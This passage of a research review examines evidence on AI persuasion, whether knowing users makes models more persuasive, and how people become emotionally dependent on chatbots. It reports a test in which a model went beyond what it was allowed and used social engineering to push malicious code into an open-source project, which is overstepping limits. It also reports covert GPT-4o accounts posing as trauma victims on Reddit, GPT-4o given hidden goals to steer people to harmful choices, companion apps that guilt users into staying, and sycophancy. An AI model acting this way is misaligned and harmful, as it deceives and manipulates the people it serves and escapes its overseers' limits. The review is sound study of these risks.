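Outside experiments, people aren't paid to hear a whole argument. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, considers persuasiveness easy compared with getting someone's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model would cost $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful for a campaign but far smaller than the saving on writing the messages, which a model can do for almost nothing.

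In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of such influence in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found very little. His most telling example is a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those, or two or three in every 1,000 targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by the full 13 points measured in the laboratory, the average shift across all the targeted voters would have been about 0.2 points.

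Tadepalli's other evidence is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. But polls can miss for many reasons, and viewers can't get answers to their objections from an advertisement, so the advertisements' failure is poor evidence about chatbots. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations attracted much engagement, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. That report was published in 2024, before most of the models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments existed.

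He argues that experiments make persuasion uniquely easy, because participants volunteer their attention, probably do not hold their views very strongly and trust the AI by default. This argument has some merit, and it also affects the comparison with professionals. A canvasser's hardest task may be getting a stranger to listen, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study every persuader had a participant who was already willing to do so.

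Their results partly address the strength of people's views. The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among participants who were initially relatively opposed to the policy, and 3.7 among those who were relatively favourable. The advantage therefore did not depend on a friendly audience. However, people who already agree have less room to move, and someone can disagree with a policy without caring much about it. Hackenburg and colleagues largely accept the objection about attention. They note that 14 minutes of sustained conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that for mass persuasion, a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

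Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch's best guess is that AI is between a median person and a median professional in persuasive ability. This is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' results because Linch is rating a much broader set of abilities, including building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups believe. A model could be mediocre at most of these even if it were the best in the world at a 14-minute argument.

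### Influence that nobody notices

AI persuasion is hard to find in the world partly because some of the people using it would hide it. Linch describes a case that came to light only because the persuaders were academics. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's users. They posed as, among other things, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

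In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of those from the same forum. That rating measures the quality of arguments, while the other figure measures their success. Linch still thinks the gap suggests that controlled studies may understate what models can do, partly because ethics rules stop researchers from letting a model lie as freely as a fraudster would.

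The Zurich accounts persuaded people who were neither paid nor warned, which answers part of Tadepalli's objection. The part about attention still applies, because people on that forum ask strangers to argue with them.

Covert influence on elections can also go undetected. If polls can miss by four points, they would not reveal a one-point effect from chatbots. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it catches, which may well be the clumsiest. But people can explain away any lack of evidence by appealing to hidden influence, so this argument should not carry too much weight. A technology that moved large numbers of voters by 10 points would be very hard to hide. The sceptics' evidence therefore counts strongly against large effects on elections, but much less against small ones. It is hardly relevant to private fraud, because victims' losses do not show up in polls and victims may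 be too ashamed to report them.

Another reply is that it is still early. Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, and the midterms followed within months. Campaigns may not yet have learned to use models that can out-argue a champion debater, and Linch adds that published studies lag well behind the newest systems. This is a good reason not to treat the midterms as conclusive, but a weaker reason to expect a surge, because a better model does not by itself make a voter answer a text message.

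The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) takes a moderate view of the risk. It draws on dozens of the institute's own studies, with more than 80,000 participants, and treats it as established that AI is more persuasive than human experts in short text conversations. It also cites reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities to get hired by Western companies, and that extremists have used it to expand recruitment. In one of the institute's tests in the summer of 2026, a model working on a computer security challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

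The institute acknowledges that such examples do not show how effective AI influence is. The examples do suggest that voters are a poor model for some likely targets of that influence. Recruiters have to read job applications and software maintainers have to consider proposed changes, so they can't ignore strangers as easily as a voter can ignore a campaign text.

Political campaigns have a harder time getting people's attention than products people choose to open. The woman with the packed bag would probably delete a political message, but she answers her suitor every night and might tell a companion app things she has told nobody else. Hackenburg and colleagues studied people who had no prior relationship with their persuaders, and did not test whether repeated conversations with the same AI would make its influence last or grow.

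## Does knowing the person make a model more persuasive?

The AI that beat champion debaters was talking to strangers, and its lead over the best debaters disappeared when it had to write at a human pace. This casts some doubt on premise 2, that reading people well makes a persuader more effective. A direct test must vary only what the persuader knows about the target.

### A game of selective disclosure

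Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, ran such a test with the persuasion game introduced in the first section. The three proposals might be AI policies. Each policy raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, which are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine facts, three about each policy, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things, and picks the proposal that looks best based on the facts it has.

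Suppose the persuader wants Proposal A, and the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. The target gives a proposal one point for each thing it raises and takes one away for each thing it lowers. Four facts are missing: A speeds up development, C reduces safety, and B both speeds up development and raises trust. With some simple numbers filled in, the game looks like this:

| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Choice |
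|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development, and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

If the persuader only praises A, the result is a tie, and the target keeps its earlier choice. If the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B. To get the target to choose A, the persuader has to reveal one fact in favour of A and one against C, and say nothing about B. The same message would count against A if the target disliked fast development, so the persuader needs to know the target's preferences.

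The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the revealed condition, but has to find out by asking in the hidden condition. Guessing rarely works, because the persuader must mention two particular facts and avoid two others. A persuader that picks a fact at random six times from the nine, with repeats allowed, avoids both harmful facts about 22% of the time, and in about 34% of those cases it also mentions both useful ones. This gives it a 7.5% chance of winning, and no other number of random picks does better.

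### How o3 did against a bot and against people

Moore and colleagues compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders in three experiments. In the first, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, offered no other information and changed its choice only in response to relevant facts. In the second, people played the program's part. The researchers told them what to value and paid them a $1 bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the human targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won.

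| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

The o3 model did no better than chance against the bot in the hidden condition. It did at least as well as the human persuaders in every condition when the targets were people, although its lead was statistically significant only in the revealed conditions.

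The model failed against the bot largely because it argued before asking questions. In the hidden condition, it stated 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while human persuaders stated 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. In one game, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up development and raise public trust, then learned that the bot disliked both effects. It then claimed that the proposal's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects, but effects in the game have no sizes, and the bot ignored the claim.

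The same approach worked on people. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values less than once every two games, yet it won half the games. Part of the reason is that people volunteer what they want more readily than the bot does, though that can't be the whole explanation. If o3 had used those hints to choose the right facts, the same facts would have convinced the bot, but the researchers found that the bot would have picked o3's proposal in only 2% of those games.

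Some of the difference comes from ties. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its first choice, whereas people may have gone along with the persuader. None of the human targets chose worse than the bot would have with the same information. In other conversations, o3 seems to have tried to change what people valued, for instance by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. That kind of argument could persuade a person but had no effect on the bot, whose values never changed.

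Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at persuasion without showing any sign of planning theory of mind. The human persuaders' behaviour supports this, since they could work out what someone thought but often didn't bother. They asked about six questions per game when they had no alternative against the bot, but fewer than two when they faced other people.

The researchers also suggest that people have a causal model of other minds, while o3 has only learned which kinds of argument tend to go with success. The evidence for this is weaker. They acknowledge that o3 may have failed because it plans poorly over several steps, or because the bot broke the ordinary habits of conversation. o3 also scored 65% in the revealed condition, which suggests that it could make good use of people's answers if it asked enough questions.

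### What a newer model might change

The weakness persisted through at least one improvement in reasoning. In their earlier study, Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, which won 78% of games against the bot in the revealed condition but did not reliably beat chance in the hidden one. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment since, and o3 dates from April 2025. GPT-5 succeeded at instilling beliefs through its actions in the different test described earlier, which gives some reason to doubt that newer models still have this weakness.

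If a newer model succeeded against the bot, the main finding would still hold, because o3 has already persuaded people without the skill this requires. But the newer model might be more persuasive than o3. A model that asked the right questions would get roughly the information the persuader is given in the revealed condition, so the results from that condition give a rough idea of how much the skill would help. With that information, o3 rose from 51% to 66% in the second experiment and from 43% to 94% in the third.

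These gains are uncertain. The first could be due to chance. The second rests on only 18 games in the revealed condition, after the researchers excluded most of the third experiment's games, usually because the target's first choice did not fit the values in their survey answers. When the researchers put those games back, the gain was no longer statistically significant. Still, these results are the paper's most direct evidence on premise 2, and they point in its favour. o3 could persuade people without working out their states of mind, and it probably did better when it was given that information. An app that has stored what its users want is in a similar position.

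### Facts did more than personal details

The game also makes knowing the target unusually valuable, because the right facts to use depend on the target. This knowledge may matter less in political arguments. For example, a claim that a policy would shorten hospital waiting lists probably helps the case for it with nearly everyone.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, before the contest with champion debaters. They had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. They tried three kinds of personalisation. One gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it. The other two added nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party. One of these used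 the combined information to train the model, and the other used it to choose between the model's possible replies.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and none of the methods added more than 1 point. Several other changes did more:

- Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.
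- Training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points, according to the trend across models.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers attribute this to post-training, which is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

Two of the strategies that depend most on understanding the listener were also less effective than a basic instruction to be persuasive. These were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences before making a case.

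The successful methods all produced many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between all the conditions tested. This correlation does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but it is consistent with o3's tendency to state many facts and with the results of the later contest with debaters.

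The extra persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive choices of model, instructions, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims may be a by-product, since one model instructed to make things up became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. A model that has to produce more facts may run out of true ones.

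These results count against one version of premise 2, in which a model persuades someone by knowing their age, politics and stated opinion, but they do not show that psychological modelling is useless for persuasion. One of the post-training methods used a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind given the conversation so far. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but only about 0.6 for commercial ones.

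Predicting how people will react to a remark is a kind of psychological modelling, even if the predictor doesn't know anyone's age or party. The method also worked on a small model, raising the persuasive effect of a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Some of this gain may again have come from facts, because the method also led models to make slightly more claims. The experiment cannot separate a better sense of what people find convincing from a preference for replies full of information.

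### Studies that found gains from tailoring

Other researchers have found that tailoring helps. In Matz, Teeny and colleagues' *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), early OpenAI models wrote advertisements and appeals for people with particular traits. For example, they wrote iPhone advertisements for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and for someone "reserved and quiet". Across several experiments with 1,788 participants in total, people tended to prefer the messages that matched their own traits. Of the 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. Telling people that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality made no detectable difference.

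Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they have personal information about their opponent. Each of 900 participants debated a social or political question for ten minutes with either a person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 had 81% higher odds of bringing participants closer to its side than human opponents without them. GPT-4 without the facts had 22% higher odds, but that difference could be due to chance. The facts did not detectably help human opponents, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to use them.

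The 81% figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Testing premise 2 requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts. The two estimates imply that the facts raised its odds of persuading someone by about half, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, against the usual cut-off of 0.05). Hölbling and colleagues found only one study in their review that had explicitly tested personalisation, so for some time there was little to compare a result like this with.

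The main studies differ in what the model knew, what it had to write and what the researchers compared it with:

| Study | Personal information | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, most experiments | One trait or political outlook | Short advertisement or appeal | A message for a different type of person | People usually preferred the match |
| Matz and colleagues, final experiment | The person's most pronounced trait | Short advertisement | A generic advertisement | A gain for a trip to Rome, no clear gain for trainers |
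| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | One or two sentences per debate stage | GPT-4 without the facts | A moderate gain, just significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Stated opinion and reasons, in some versions with nine further facts | Conversation of up to ten turns | The same kind of conversation without the information | 0.43 points |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare tailored messages with. If an introvert prefers an advertisement for introverts to one for extraverts, the first may be better than a generic advertisement, or the second may be worse. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested both possibilities using appeals for donations. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one of two experiments. A study that compares only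 correctly and wrongly tailored messages can therefore find a large benefit from tailoring even when a generic message would have done just as well.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Most of Matz and colleagues' participants rated how persuasive a message was, and *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the advertisements suited their level of openness to experience. But people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their minds. Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots of Persuasion*, found that participants tended to donate more after talking to pessimistic charity chatbots than to optimistic ones, even though they judged the pessimistic ones less trustworthy and less competent.

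Matz and colleagues' final experiment is the best evidence of a real gain, because it compared tailored advertisements with generic ones and measured how much people would pay. Those who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome offered $117 more than those who first saw a generic one. The offers were hypothetical, and the gain for Nike trainers was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a trip gives a writer more to tailor than trainers do, such as nightlife for an extravert or unplanned wandering for someone who hates schedules. Such details may also be good reasons to take the trip, so the gain is not evidence of manipulation.

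Message length may explain the rest of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had to choose which point to make. They found no meaningful difference in writing style between the tailored and untailored versions, and suspect that the facts about the person helped GPT-4 choose which issues to raise. A model that can make 25 claims in a conversation hardly needs to choose, because a few of them will probably suit any reader.

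Chance could also explain part of it. Salvi and colleagues held 150 debates for each combination of opponent and information, so their estimates are imprecise. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure an effect of less than half a point only because they had so many participants. On present evidence, basic personal facts probably make a model slightly more persuasive, and the advantage is greatest when the model must write briefly or when people's tastes differ.

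### The same knowledge with different goals

These studies all tested whether information about a person helps a model that is already trying to persuade them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changed the model's goal instead. Its 233 participants faced hypothetical choices about money, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably did not exist, one over budget and one with a costly subscription.

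Participants rated the options, discussed them with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The neutral version tried to help. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of steering the participant to one harmful option. The third version had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

Adding the list of tactics to the hidden goal made no detectable difference. In the emotional scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the hidden goal alone and in 41% or 42% with the tactics as well, compared with 13% for the neutral version. In the financial scenarios, the figure was about 60% for both manipulative versions. The paper gives both 28% and 36% for the neutral version, but either is well below 60%.

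The study did not test whether psychology makes manipulation more effective, because all three versions received the participant's scores on a short personality test, and both manipulative versions were instructed to reason about the participant's beliefs, desires, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying. The only psychology the simpler manipulative version lacked was the list of tactics, most of which GPT-4o had probably learned from its training data. With about 39 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the list. Changes in the participants' ratings hint that the tactics made manipulation more effective for the financial choices and less effective for the emotional ones.

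The tactics may even have made the model's ulterior motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants who interacted with the version with tactics mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the version with only the goal.

The comparison with the neutral version matters more for deciding whether to restrict these models. The neutral version had the same personality scores as the other versions, but people who talked to it made far fewer harmful choices. The harm therefore depended on the model's objective, and giving the model a personality profile was not enough to cause it. The profile may still have made the manipulative versions more harmful, because none of them was tested without it.

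### What knowledge gathered over months might add

Most of this evidence concerns short encounters and thin profiles. A fraudster who knows only that the woman with the packed bag is 34, employed and votes Labour can't tell that she dreads an empty flat. Finding that such facts don't improve persuasion is therefore weak evidence about whether knowing her fear would. Hackenburg and colleagues went further by giving models people's own explanations of their opinions, but a few lines about a policy are still very different from months of private conversations about a marriage.

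Someone who has known a person for a long time also has a record of what has worked on them. The fraudster can learn that the woman withdraws when he flatters her and answers at once when he says he can't sleep. Such a record could help him even if he never understood her reactions, as it helped Centaur in section 2. *MERIT* (2026) describes a research system that stores past sessions, the strategies that worked on a particular user and the concessions that user made in negotiations. Its designers want it to adapt over years of contact.

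There is little evidence so far that knowing the person makes a model better at persuading real people. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), models persuaded significantly better when they could see a client's full profile, but another model judged the outcome. Over six turns, personalisation scores stopped rising before persuasion scores did, so a longer conversation did not necessarily fit the client better. Even the five-day trial of personalisation covered in the next section is short compared with a relationship that lasts for months.

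The experiments also don't measure how well a model could help a fraudster choose whom to write to and when to ask for money, which is one of the main advantages a fraudster could gain from reading people. Researchers assign participants to persuaders at random, which is the right way to measure the effect of a message but leaves out this kind of selection. A model that could pick out the loneliest 20 people among 10,000 might make fraud much more profitable even if its messages were no more persuasive than before, and an average effect of half a point across people chosen at random would not reveal this.

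None of this shows that knowing a person well makes a model much more persuasive. People may resist a persuader who knows too much about them, and a model may misinterpret what it has stored. A direct test would give the same model months of someone's conversations in one condition and withhold them in the other, then measure what the person decides. Nobody appears to have published such a test, although companies whose chatbots remember their users already have the data to run it.

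## How do people become emotionally dependent on a chatbot?

A companion app can keep a user coming back every night without changing her mind about anything. Emotional capture works mainly through attachment that builds up over time, so experiments on 14-minute arguments are a poor guide to it, and premise 2 has to be tested separately for it. Researchers have studied six ways a chatbot might create or exploit attachment: repeated contact, displays of affection, getting the user to confide, remembering what she said, pressing her not to leave, and flattery. Premise 2 holds for emotional capture only if some of these depend on understanding the user accurately, and most of them require very little understanding of her.

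### How many people use chatbots for company

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of 2,028 British adults said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. Most used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, and few used products designed for companionship.

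Relationships and personal reflection are still a small part of what people discuss with chatbots. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which 1.9% of messages concerned these topics. Dependence is rarer. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was over a million people.

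Gallup also found that young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show which came first. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, chatbots may take up time that people would have spent with friends, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may cause both. Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

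Experiments that change how much people use AI can help show whether that use affects them. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. The two-week group also met more people in person and spent more time socialising.

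Participants knew which group they were in, so those who expected a break from technology to help may have reported that it did. But AI use may also make people lonelier without any attachment, because they no longer need to ask a colleague for help. Most participants (84%) used AI mainly for productivity, and some described asking other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot. Restricting psychological modelling would not prevent this kind of loneliness.

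### Three trials of repeated use

Three large trials have followed people through days or weeks of conversation. One is Kirk and colleagues' trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, by Google DeepMind, from September 2026.

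| Trial | Participants | Conversations | What the researchers varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | How strongly the model sought a relationship, whether the topics were emotional or political, and whether it remembered earlier conversations |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for four weeks | Text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the topics were personal, impersonal or up to the user |
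| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 15 to 20 minutes of relationship advice a day for five days | Whether the model had no personal information, a memory of earlier conversations or a profile from a survey |

None of the trials randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so they are much better at comparing kinds of chatbot than at showing how chatbots affect people in general.

### Repeated contact

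In the Google DeepMind trial, people felt closer to the model with each session, whether or not it had any information about them. They also came to rate it as more competent and useful. By the end, they were more willing to say that it is acceptable to seek friendship from a chatbot or tell it intimate things. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that exposure mattered more than personalisation.

The evidence on personalisation is stronger than the evidence on exposure, because only personalisation was randomly assigned. Everyone in the trial had five conversations, so there was no comparison group for exposure. Closeness may have risen because of the contact itself, because each day brought a new topic, or because people who had agreed to talk to a chatbot all week felt obliged to report progress.

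Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, and someone who is becoming attached will probably stay longer, so attachment could equally have caused the longer use. Most people did not become dependent. The average dependence score after a week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average participant talked for a little over five minutes a day, while the heaviest user averaged nearly 28.

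If repeated contact does create attachment, people can become attached to a model that has no psychological insight, just as they grow fond of radio presenters who don't know them. Understanding its users may make a model pleasant enough that they return, but they may also return to a model because it helps with homework.

### Displays of affection

Kirk and colleagues changed the warmth of Meta's Llama 3.1 by altering its internal activity. They found a direction in this activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship, which includes joking, expressing feelings, claiming personal experiences and showing an interest in the user. Adding this "steering vector" makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. The researchers could therefore set the model's warmth on a scale from −1 to +1, and participants could not change the setting through conversation.

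On 100-point scales, people felt 6 points sadder at the end of conversations with the warmer versions than with the colder ones, and 10 points more understood. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship after using the warmer versions. The effects were greatest at a warmth level of about +0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. The typical model released in 2025 would have a warmth level of about +0.28, and models have been getting warmer each year.

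Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it. During the month, signs of liking weakened while a sign of wanting grew stronger. In the first session, people found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. The feeling of being understood also declined, and faster with the warmer models. Yet sadness about conversations ending increased, most of all in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

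Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own ratings changed, and found that 23% wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional topics.

This pattern is at most an early sign of dependence. "Wanting" here means feeling sad when a conversation ends, and a few weekly ratings are too noisy to diagnose anyone. Some of the 23% probably fell into the group by chance, so the difference between the warm and cold models is more informative than the total. The trial did not measure whether people neglected a friend or lost sleep, which would be closer to capture. It did measure emotional and social health, and a month with a warm model made no detectable difference to either.

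Making the model warmer required hardly any inference about the user, since the researchers applied the same vector for everyone. A model has to follow a conversation to respond warmly at the right moment, but the warmer models had no more information about their users than the colder ones. People still felt better understood by them. Even among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warmer version rated it 13 points more personalised. A chatbot can apparently make people feel better understood without having more information about them, which is a problem for premise 2.

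### Confiding and being remembered

Psychologists have long argued that friendships deepen as two people tell each other more about themselves, including more private things. In the Google DeepMind trial, disclosure and closeness both increased over time, but the trial cannot show that one caused the other. Kirk and colleagues' trial gives firmer evidence because it assigned topics at random. People who discussed emotional and personal matters relied on the AI more than those who debated British policy, by about 7 points after a week and 10 points after four. Their emotional health was also slightly worse at the end than the policy group's.

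Fang and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, with people assigned personal topics becoming a little less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The comparison groups may explain this, because an open-ended chat can also become personal, whereas a policy debate rarely does. The analysis also controlled for how long people talked. Because the assigned topic affected that time, the adjustment removes part of the topic's effect and makes the result harder to interpret.

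A chatbot needs little insight into a user to get her to confide. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the personal topics came from a fixed list, which included a prompt about what the participant was most grateful for. But any later inference about the user draws on what she says in reply. If a chatbot's knowledge of a user deepens her attachment, a model that remembers her disclosures should deepen it more than one that forgets them.

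The trials found little sign of this. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people easily noticed whether the model remembered them, but memory did not make it more likeable or engaging. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points, compared with 14 for warmth.

Akbulut and colleagues gave some of their models more information about the participants. In one group, the model received a summary of all the participant's earlier conversations, and in another, it received a profile based on a long questionnaire about personality, life events, hobbies and personal circumstances. Average closeness over the five days was 4.16 without personal information, 4.18 with the summary and 4.22 with the profile. These differences are negligible, even though people in both personalised groups clearly noticed that the model knew about them.

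Personalisation did have some other effects. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. At that point the model had no earlier conversations with the memory group to draw on, so the instructions to personalise may themselves have put people off. People in the group without personalisation and in the memory group became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those in the group with the survey profile did not.

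One result fits the worry about memory better. The number of personal details people disclosed grew faster when the model remembered them, although these people did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference in average disclosures (3.3 against 3.0) fell just short of statistical significance. If the result holds up, memory could slowly give a company more information about its users without their noticing.

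A more important limitation for premise 2 is that Akbulut and colleagues told their models to use what participants had stated and not to speculate about anything else. The models could mention a user's divorce if she had listed it, but they were not supposed to work out that she dreads being home alone. The trial shows that having personal information did little for closeness over five days, but it did not test whether inferring something the user never said would do more. Kirk and colleagues' trial lasted longer, but it used Llama 3.1, which was well behind the best models even in 2025.

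### Pressure not to leave

Section 1 described companion apps that respond to a goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting at something left unsaid. To measure how common this is, De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six apps. Five of them replied manipulatively, in 37% of cases on average: PolyBuzz in 59%, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

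The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave whenever they liked. In another, 1,137 people read the same kinds of replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
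|---|---|---|
| A neutral or friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| A hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleading that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

Many of those who kept talking still wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of these conversations and found that three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, as they might with a person who wanted them to stay. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

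Everyone in each group received the same sentence, so the replies required no insight into the user. The hint of something unsaid worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Guilt did not explain why people stayed in the experiment, but De Freitas and colleagues allow that it might need a longer relationship to have an effect. An app that knew what a particular user feels guilty about could presumably do better than a stock line, but they did not test this.

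An extra minute and a half is far from dependence, and the experiments do not show whether people who get such replies every night become more attached or just get used to them. Pleading and restraint made people want to leave the app for good, but the hint kept them longest with no detectable penalty, so a company has little commercial reason to avoid it. This strengthens the case for legal rules on companion chatbots (see section 7), because dissatisfied users are unlikely to solve the problem by leaving.

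### Flattery

Flattery is a form of what researchers call sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Simple sycophancy requires only the user's stated opinion. If a user writes that her sister was unreasonable, the model can agree without inferring the user's state of mind.

Recent experiments suggest that sycophantic AI can affect people's other relationships. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, which found that sycophantic advice about conflicts made people less willing to make amends. People also preferred the sycophantic model and were more willing to use it again. Another 2026 study, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, found that repeated exposure to sycophantic AI made dealing with other people feel more effortful and less satisfying. This could make the AI the user's easiest company, which is closer to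 emotional dependence than just chatting for longer.

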